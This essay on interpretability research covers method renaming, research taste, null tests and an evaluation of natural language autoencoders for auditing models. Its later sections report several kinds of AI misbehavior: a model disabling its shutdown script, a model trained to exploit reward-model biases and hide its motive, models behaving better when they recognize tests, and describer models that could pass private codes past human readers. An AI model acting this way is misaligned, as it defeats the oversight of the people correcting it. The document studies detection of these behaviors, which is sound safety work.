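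Authors made comparisons most quickly when they presented their method as a correction to a named predecessor. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and representation engineering, the most informative comparisons came in 2025, mostly from people who hadn't introduced the methods.

The new names don't account for all of this delay. The SAE papers of 2023 cited dictionary learning, and the method that beat SAEs two years later was the linear probe, which nobody had renamed. SAEs also had a different purpose. They were supposed to list all the concepts, while a probe finds one chosen concept, so probes didn't look like competitors. These six cases are also all famous, and papers that renamed something and were then forgotten might show a different pattern.

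### What physics gained from restatement

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi made a general case for reframing in a forum post that a critic later cited against Casper. Shimi was answering a complaint that bloggers rediscover famous philosophers' ideas and pretend to have had them first. He argued that science has gained a great deal from people who restated what was already known, drawing his main examples from physics.

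Potential energy is the simpler one. Suppose three bodies attract each other by gravity. Each feels two pulls, and each pull has three components, so calculating the forces directly takes 18 terms. In modern notation, Lagrange's alternative is a single function with one term for each pair,

*V* = −*G*(*m*₁*m*₂/*r*₁₂ + *m*₁*m*₃/*r*₁₃ + *m*₂*m*₃/*r*₂₃),

where *G* is a constant, each *m* is a mass and each *r* is a distance. The force on a body in any direction is minus the rate at which *V* changes as the body moves that way. The function contains no information that the 18 terms lacked, and Shimi calls it a computational trick. But physicists came to treat energy as a basic quantity, and Schrödinger's equation in quantum mechanics contains *V* and no forces at all.

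The Lagrangian does something similar for motion. It is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, and the equation of motion follows from one rule:

d/d*t* (∂*L*/∂*v*) = ∂*L*/∂*x*.

For a falling ball at height *x*, *L* = ½*mv*² − *mgx*, and the Euler–Lagrange equation, d/d*t*(∂*L*/∂*v*) = ∂*L*/∂*x*, becomes *ma* = −*mg*, which is Newton's second law. The Euler–Lagrange equation has the same form in any coordinates, so a physicist can describe a pendulum by its angle alone and never calculate the force in the rod.

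The Lagrangian formulation of mechanics changed which problems people could solve and which theories they tried to write, so it would be wrong to call it a mere relabeling, even though no experiment with balls or pendulums can distinguish it from Newton's. A reframing can therefore be valuable without changing any predictions at the time, though in this case the full value took over a century to appear.

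Shimi credits the Lagrangian formulation with the principle of least action, but a reader pointed out that William Rowan Hamilton introduced the modern form of action in 1834, 21 years after Lagrange died. Lagrange had described an earlier version as just "a simple and general result of the laws of mechanics". Shimi's example therefore makes the mistake he criticizes, which is crediting original thinkers with insights that came from later restatements.

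Lagrange and Hamilton knew Newton's work, and a student can derive one formulation from another in a few lines, so someone who learns the new one can still use everything written in the old. Many reframings lack this advantage. The physics examples are also famous successes, and few histories of physics describe the restatements that led nowhere, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often reframing helps.

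### Casper's case against separate vocabularies

Casper objects to reframing without such a translation. He suggests that the terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition" may have caused generational isolation, in which people who learned the new terms never found the older work. They could miss a lot. In a 2022 survey of interpretability that Casper co-wrote, work from the AI safety community made up a significant part of only 4 of 21 subsections. He also argues that people who read more widely make less similar choices about what to work on, which matters when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

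Shimi and Casper disagree less than they seem to. Shimi's best examples come with a translation between the old and new terms, and several of his readers asked for one. One urged people to keep pointing out correspondences with older work, to be helpful and not as a "gotcha". Another noted that a missing pointer especially bothers experts, who know the earlier work but can't tell whether the new version is worth their time.

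Once somebody has published how two methods correspond, a second name does little harm. But finding the correspondence requires knowing both literatures, and separate vocabularies reduce the number of people who do. For example, elementary algebra shows that a probe and a difference in means are the same in special cases, but that doesn't help someone who has heard of only one of them.

### Should newcomers read first?

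Casper says he has often heard safety researchers tell junior colleagues to dive into projects rather than focus much on the literature. Nanda's published advice is milder. In his early guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, he recommends spending at least a third of one's time writing code and exploring a model's internals, "not just reading papers", which leaves up to two thirds for reading.

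By 2025 his advice had moved closer to what Casper describes. He told newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then start a series of projects of one to five days each. He said that spending months reading before writing any code was a common mistake.

The best argument for this advice is that it gives beginners fast feedback. A simple experiment on a small model takes minutes, so a beginner can be wrong many times in a day and learn from each mistake. Having a project also makes it easier to tell which papers matter and which details to remember. Nanda adds that the field goes through fads, and newcomers who catch up by reading often start work on topics that experienced researchers have already abandoned. In 2025, he counted small refinements of SAEs among these topics.

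This is a strong defense of the advice as a way to learn research skills, but it doesn't help much with judging originality. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about novelty in their first projects, which is sensible as long as they consider it before they publish. His 2025 list of essential techniques includes linear probes, so newcomers who follow it will know how to run one of the most important baselines. But they may miss the older literature's warnings about badly designed probes, which can appear to work.

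### Attention in crowded fields

Even people who read a lot have to choose which papers to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined how those choices change as a field grows, using 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects.

They had predicted that a large number of new papers would favor established work, for two reasons. Overloaded readers understand a new paper mainly by relating it to ones they already know, so authors have to tie their work to famous papers. When too many ideas appear at once, they also compete for attention, and none has time to spread gradually through the field.

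| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in successive years | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to enter the top 0.1% by citations | 9 years | Under a year |
| Share of new papers that count as disruptive | 49% | 13% |

The middle row uses papers from 1980 and covers only the few that ever reached that point. In a large field, these papers rose almost immediately, too fast for readers to have found them gradually through other papers' references. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

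The disruption score can't distinguish a new idea from an old one whose origins people have stopped citing, so it needs care in any argument about renaming. It compares the number of later papers that cite a work but not its sources with the number that cite both. Suppose ten later papers cite a new work, and eight of them also cite its sources. Another ten cite only the sources. The score is (2 − 8) / 20 = −0.3, so the work counts as developing older ideas. If the new work's vocabulary catches on and only two of the ten still cite the sources, the score becomes (8 − 2) / 20 = 0.3, and the same work counts as disruptive.

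Chu and Evans didn't study terminology or duplicated work. Their first mechanism would seem to discourage new names, since it pushes authors to use the vocabulary of famous papers, but it helps explain what happens after a new name becomes famous. Later authors adopt the name so that readers know where their work fits, as some NLP researchers did with "mechanistic interpretability", and the older name becomes harder to find.

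The study's evidence about cause is also limited. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether fields settle on a fruitful canon as they mature, which then helps them grow. They found an effect of field size beyond the effect of time but couldn't rule out other explanations. A stable canon also doesn't have to mean stagnation. They concede that molecular biology has advanced, though its most-cited paper has been the same every year since 1982.

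Interpretability is much smaller than most of the subjects in the study, and many of its results appear on blogs that a citation database doesn't cover, so the study's numbers don't transfer to it. But people in interpretability are probably overloaded with reading too, because they also have to keep up with the rest of machine learning.

### How new names could train bad taste

Research taste is the ability to judge which work will prove worthwhile before the results are known. Nanda compares it to a neural network that learns from very few examples. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but finding out whether a project was worth doing can take months or years. So people also learn from mentors and from seeing which published papers succeeded.

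Renaming distorts the second of these sources. Suppose researchers try five different ideas, and one works. A newcomer who saw all five would estimate a success rate of 20%. If the successful idea appears in four papers under four names, the newcomer counts four successes and four failures and estimates 50%. Someone who counted Activation Addition, contrastive activation addition and linear artificial tomography as separate successes would make this kind of mistake, and might overestimate how often new methods in the area succeed.

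A memorable name can also attract attention within days, while evidence that a method is useful may take years. A student who adjusts to the earlier signal will get better at naming things. The same problem could easily enter a formal test. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, defines a good project as one whose paper gathers citations quickly, though its authors suspect that this measure is flawed. Training a model on that target would reward it for learning which names catch on.

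The same incentives punish researchers for rediscovering important old results, even though doing so independently shows that they chose a worthwhile problem and solved it. One of Shimi's readers described a yeshiva, a school for studying Jewish texts, where everyone celebrated when a student rediscovered a previous writer's argument, and the earlier the writer, the better. An interpretability supervisor could likewise treat a student's rediscovery of linear probes as evidence of taste, while still telling the student not to publish it as new.

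This argument is based on incentives and may overstate the effect. Experienced researchers may recognize an existing method under a new name, and a mentor who does can correct a student long before the citations appear.

### How well experts and models judge proposals

Research taste is hard to measure because experts disagree about what is worthwhile. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a test from cases where experienced AI safety researchers agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the research proposals, and four researchers scored each group individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test measures how often a judge prefers the same proposal as the experts.

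Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was 53%. It rose to 68% for judgments made after discussion by people who reported strong confidence. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs. Some of the early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

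The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%), while guessing would match 46 on average. The gap is slightly less than two standard deviations, so even the best score is only weak evidence that a model can judge better than chance. Baig and colleagues report that frontier models scored between about 41% and 60%. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

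These figures don't show that the experts were right, since nobody carried out the proposals. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 53% is at least as informative as the model scores. If experienced researchers' first impressions agree that little, a student who learns taste from one mentor is partly learning that mentor's preferences.

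Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, tested research taste by running experiments that models had proposed. Six models read seven recent NLP papers, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Other AI agents then tried to carry out all 415 experiments, and three models audited the results. They judged 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that reviewers didn't find obvious.

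The models were better at producing worthwhile experiments than at choosing among them. The experiment they ranked highest was the auditors' favorite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. But the experiment they wrote down first did about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The models tended to write the obvious ideas first and then rank them highest.

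Kanke notes that models produced every label and that the study has no human baseline. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models tested. "New" mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet, because the original papers were only weeks or months old. If developers used labels like these to train research agents, a renamed experiment might well pass as new, since automated searches tend to miss older work that uses different terms.

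### Google DeepMind's turn to concrete tasks

One way to keep attractive names from distorting research taste is to get evidence of usefulness sooner. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposed this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda presented in a talk on December 1, 2025. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks and now advises researchers to choose a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe, and a "proxy task" that measures progress toward it on today's models.

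The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behavior, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. SAEs didn't do better than this simple vector, despite the effort that had gone into them.

The team drew a similar lesson from its own work on SAEs in 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Improving this accuracy taught the researchers little about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned far more from practical tests, including the one on harmful requests.

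The post also recommends trying the simplest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

Names matter much less under this approach. Two identical methods will get the same score on the same task whatever their inventors call them, and a comparison with the simplest method will often include the older one. In the post, the team says its new approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability and adds that "semantics are unimportant here". The team also doesn't claim that its ideas are unique, and it thanks Casper, Greenblatt and others for making the same points earlier.

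Task scores won't restore missing credit, though, or reveal failures that the task doesn't cover. The team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception.

### Concepts whose use comes later

The first commenter under the post objected that this way of thinking steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

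*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that the objection might be correct and that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a task in mind. Team members disagree about how many should. But they think most researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next person choosing what to work on should probably pick something more practical. They still allow for exploration, with a check for signs of progress after about two weeks.

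*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) makes a different objection, to how these comparisons select methods. Interpretability methods have overhead that ordinary baselines don't, so the ones that survive are those that score well despite it, which may not be the ones that explain anything. Researchers might say they value understanding and performance equally, but over time they would keep only what improves the score.

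Whether a test can distinguish a conceptual reframing from the original depends on the task. Newton's and Lagrange's formulations of mechanics would have scored the same on a test of predictions, but counting how many problems a student could solve with each in an afternoon might have separated them immediately. A reframing can therefore be tested fairly if the test measures what people can do with the concept. However, the Lagrangian's use in quantum mechanics came too late for any deadline a research team could have set.

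Superposition is a harder case for the DeepMind team. In its post, the team holds work on toy models to a higher standard because the models' quirks may not generalize, but it also names superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years. The best-known evidence for superposition comes from a toy model. Under a two-week rule, a researcher in 2022 might have been told to work on something else.

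Lindsey's practice lies between the two positions. According to the post, his team follows its curiosity until it understands a behavior, and uses objective tasks mainly to check the result at the end. Under the post's broad definition, testing any prediction that could turn out false counts as a task. Superposition would have qualified, and researchers could have run Cammarata's test on smaller image models years before he did.

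## How a safety researcher can read such a paper, with a worked example

A conference reviewer decides whether a paper adds enough to publish. A safety researcher usually has to decide something else, such as whether a company should count a tool's readings as evidence when deciding whether to release a model. The tool doesn't have to be new for that. If it is a linear probe under another name, that mostly helps, because researchers have spent years finding out how probes go wrong. A method unlike any known one is riskier to rely on, since nobody has had time to find its failures.

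Renaming still matters to this reader, because an old method's failures carry over to the new name and the published warnings about them don't.

### A reading procedure

A reader can turn the four questions from the first section into five steps, each of which uses the result of the one before.

1. **Write the operation in plain mathematics.** Put down what goes in, what comes out and exactly what the training rewards, without any term that the paper introduces. If the training doesn't reward a property, such as truthfulness, the reader needs separate evidence for it.
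2. **Search by operation, not by name.** Describe the formula in ordinary words, search for that description, and follow the references of the closest match.
3. **List the older method's known failures.** For each one, ask whether the new version removes it and what experiment would show that.
4. **Find the strongest old baseline and a null test.** A null test runs the same method where it should find nothing.
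5. **Decide separately what to believe about the method, the finding and the concept.** A reader can rely on a finding while rejecting the paper's description of it.

### How null tests work

A medical test that is positive for 90% of sick people is useless if it is also positive for 90% of healthy people. In interpretability, a network with random weights can serve as the healthy group because it has learned nothing.

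In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from a trained image network with maps from the same network after they randomized its weights, either all at once or layer by layer.

A model with two input pixels shows how a method can fail. Let the output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with pixels (0, 10) and trained weights (3, −1). The gradient equals the weights, so it changes completely if we replace them with random weights of (−2, 4). But some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which gives (0, −10) before the replacement and (0, 40) after it. Both maps leave the first pixel blank and highlight the second, because the first pixel is black. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same effect in a picture of a bird, whose outline stays visible however much of the network is random.

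*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods Adebayo's team tested fully passed. A retest, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), left out the multiplication by the input for several methods. For methods that don't modify the gradients, the rank correlation between maps from before and after randomization then fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was random, as it should. Passing the test is necessary but proves little by itself, since a method that drew random noise for every network would pass too.

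The random-weights result for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mentioned earlier comes from the same kind of test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia language models of many sizes with versions randomized in several ways. In many settings, neither the interpretability scores nor the reconstruction measures distinguished trained models from random ones. One likely reason is that even a random network's activations preserve information about the input word, and a feature for a single word is easy to describe.

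*SAEBench* (2025) narrowed that result. On most tests that use labeled data, SAEs from a trained Pythia model clearly beat those from a random one. The random model scored higher on one test, though that comparison may be misleading because probes on random models start from a lower accuracy. The null test therefore discredited a popular way of scoring SAEs, but not SAEs themselves.

The right null test depends on the claim. Replacing the trained weights with random ones removes what the network has learned. For a tool that describes activations in words, a researcher can also swap the descriptions between inputs, so that they no longer match the activations. Another option is to withhold the activations and see what someone could have guessed from the text alone.

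### Natural language autoencoders as a formula

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a competitor to SAEs, in May 2026. NLAs are a good example for the whole procedure because Anthropic already relies on them in safety audits.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer *V* receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a short text *z*. The reconstructor *R* reads only that text and outputs a vector. Training reduces the average of

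|*h* − *R*(*z*)|², where *z* is a text sampled from *V*(*h*).

This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a few sentences in place of a sparse list of numbers. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because choosing words isn't differentiable. For the open models in the study, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

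The team reports the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the NLA has an error of 0.15 and guessing the average gives 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. To prevent this, the team first trains both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it learned from those summaries. The readable style therefore comes from Claude's summaries, and reconstruction only accounts for later changes in content.

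### Patchscopes, SelfIE, LatentQA and activation oracles

In ordinary words, the verbalizer inserts an activation from one run of a model into another run, whose prompt asks for a description. This insertion is called activation patching, and searching for that term leads to Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024). Both methods let a researcher put an activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and have the model finish the sentence.

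| Method | How the model learns to describe activations | What the researcher asks |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes and SelfIE, 2024 | No training if the same model describes itself | A question or an unfinished sentence |
| LatentQA, 2024 | Questions with known answers | A question |
| Activation oracles, 2025 | More kinds of question, and predicting nearby words | A question |
| NLAs, 2026 | Practice summaries, then reconstruction | The same general request every time |

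The reconstructor also resembles HyperSteer, an earlier method that trained a language model to turn written requests into steering vectors. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed an NLA-like design in 2023, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite all of this work.

A reader who searches for the complete loop, in which one player describes something and another has to recover it, will find it in a more distant literature. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, identifies the loop as a referential game, a standard setup in research on how artificial agents develop languages. The setup goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that a signal means whatever the two players settle on.

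Reconstruction lets NLAs train on any text, even when researchers don't know what an activation should contain. LatentQA can only learn from cases where they do know, such as when they hid an instruction in the prompt. NLAs also don't need a specific question, which helps when nobody knows what to ask. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its NLA descriptions kept referring to a Russian-speaking user. The team then found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

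The reconstructor also lets researchers edit a description and turn the change into a steering vector. When the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits in the description of a half-finished couplet, Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme about half the time.

### Failures of the older methods

The first of at least three warnings in the older literature is that the describing model may rely on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested LatentQA's training method and Patchscopes on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, LatentQA answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also answered 64% correctly when it was given only the original text and no activations.

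They then taught a model invented facts about invented people and had a copy that hadn't learned them describe its activations. Neither method recovered any of the facts. In the reverse test, only the describing model had learned such facts, so a faithful description should have contained none of them. Both methods still produced correct answers 12% to 50% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these may be lucky guesses, but even the guesses must have come from the describing model.

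The second warning is that NLAs can invent plausible details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and didn't become rarer with training. They also deleted claims from descriptions one at a time. Removing true claims worsened reconstruction most, but removing false claims on a related subject worsened it more than removing unrelated false claims.

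Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness rather than truth. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king from it still moves the reconstruction toward the right region. They argue more generally that a description can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does.

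The third warning comes from referential games, where two players can develop a private code. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "even" for odd numbers and "odd" for even ones, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstruction error would be the same, but a human reader would believe the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out.

Researchers have to check for such codes with experiments instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. Denamganaï found some sign of a private code in one of two open NLAs. Private codes seem to be a small problem so far, unlike invention.

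### The auditing benchmark and its baselines

The strongest evidence for NLAs comes from an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

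Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The main interpretability baseline was an SAE trained, like the NLA, on general text. That is a fair comparison for an auditor who doesn't have the incriminating documents. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data. When auditors could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional study, searching was enough and the NLA didn't help. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that auditors found. An activation oracle would be a harder baseline to beat than an SAE, because it can also produce a description of an unexpected idea.

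Li's warning about information the describing model already has applies here. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model and had therefore absorbed the fictional study, so it might mention reward models whatever activation it received. One of the team's side results counts against this, because NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models in general. If the information came only from the verbalizer, the layer shouldn't have made that difference. The source may not matter much for an audit, where the goal is to find out what the model has learned, but it does matter to anyone who wants to find out what information the model was using at a particular moment.

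### Harder baselines and shuffled descriptions

The obvious old baseline is to read the transcript. It deserves a serious try because even counting words did surprisingly well on *AxBench*. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared reading the transcript with NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs. Three of its four authors also worked on the NLA paper, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

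The researchers collected puzzling behaviors from ordinary conversations and found causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the output range of a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. A second AI then had to predict which edits would change a behavior, either from the transcript alone or with one of the tools.

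None of the tools helped. Across all the settings tried on 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one by between −0.012 and +0.004. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. Karvonen and colleagues also described the behaviors in four of the NLA paper's case studies to two older Claude models. The models' first three guesses included the cause the NLA had suggested at least 60% of the time.

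A transcript isn't always enough, though. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still by reading the text. An auditor can therefore ask a stronger model instead of training an NLA, unless the model being audited is already the strongest available.

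For a null test, Denamganaï gave AI judges a true account of a conversation alongside false versions that changed one or two details. The judges ranked the accounts twice, first using an NLA description from that conversation and then using one from a different conversation. The second score is the floor, which is above zero because the true account may sound more natural. The result is the gain over the floor divided by the largest gain possible, the same correction as in Cohen's kappa. If a judge scores 0.40 with the wrong description and 0.46 with the right one, the result is 0.06/0.60, or 10%.

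| What the judge read | Gain in picking the true account |
|---|---|
| NLA description, Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% |
| NLA description, Gemma 3 12B | About 25% |
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |

An activation oracle did little better, gaining 19%, and the logit lens gained at most 7%. When the rival accounts described entirely different conversations, methods that used Qwen's NLA gained 58 to 74%. The descriptions identify the subject well but the details badly, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

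Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from a transcript. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Separate verdicts on NLAs

As a method, an NLA is an activation oracle that isn't asked a specific question, trained with a known kind of objective. The combination appears to have been new in 2026. Two groups arrived at it independently, which is some evidence that the training works but not that the descriptions are true.

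Two findings seem safe enough to use. The descriptions reliably indicate the general subject of an activation, and in one auditing game they pointed to a hidden motive that SAEs missed. A single detailed claim deserves little trust unless other evidence supports it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly advise reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighboring words, and checking important conclusions with other methods.

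The concept is harder to defend. Anthropic's announcement uses the phrase "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and the paper calls each description an "explanation". If the descriptions are explanations, reading one should help someone predict what the model does when the prompt changes. Karvonen and colleagues tested almost exactly this and found no benefit. "Description" fits the evidence better, and a reader who uses that word instead will expect less from the next experiment.

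A safety team can therefore use NLAs to find things worth investigating, but shouldn't clear a model just because the descriptions contain nothing alarming. The missing hint shows that an activation can contain relevant information that its description omits.

### What the procedure can't settle

The cases that matter most to safety often have no known correct answer to check against. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognized a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the team steered the model toward or away from awareness of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. These are good controls, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, even if the model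 had no belief about being tested. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own study, which covers only behaviors whose causes can be found by editing the prompt.

A careful search can also miss the most relevant predecessor, and a verdict can go out of date. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true statements and penalizing false ones in a short final phase of training. When they applied these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training made some descriptions less useful for auditing even as reconstruction improved. Results from one version of an NLA may therefore not hold for the next.

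The procedure is weakest at judging what a concept will later make possible. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of a version trained to hide a secret word, then had an NLA describe the difference. This revealed the word for most of the models they tested. Steering vectors are computed by the same kind of subtraction, and the NLA had learned to describe activations, not differences between them. Someone who traced every part of the method to its source in May 2026 would have had no particular reason to expect this to work.
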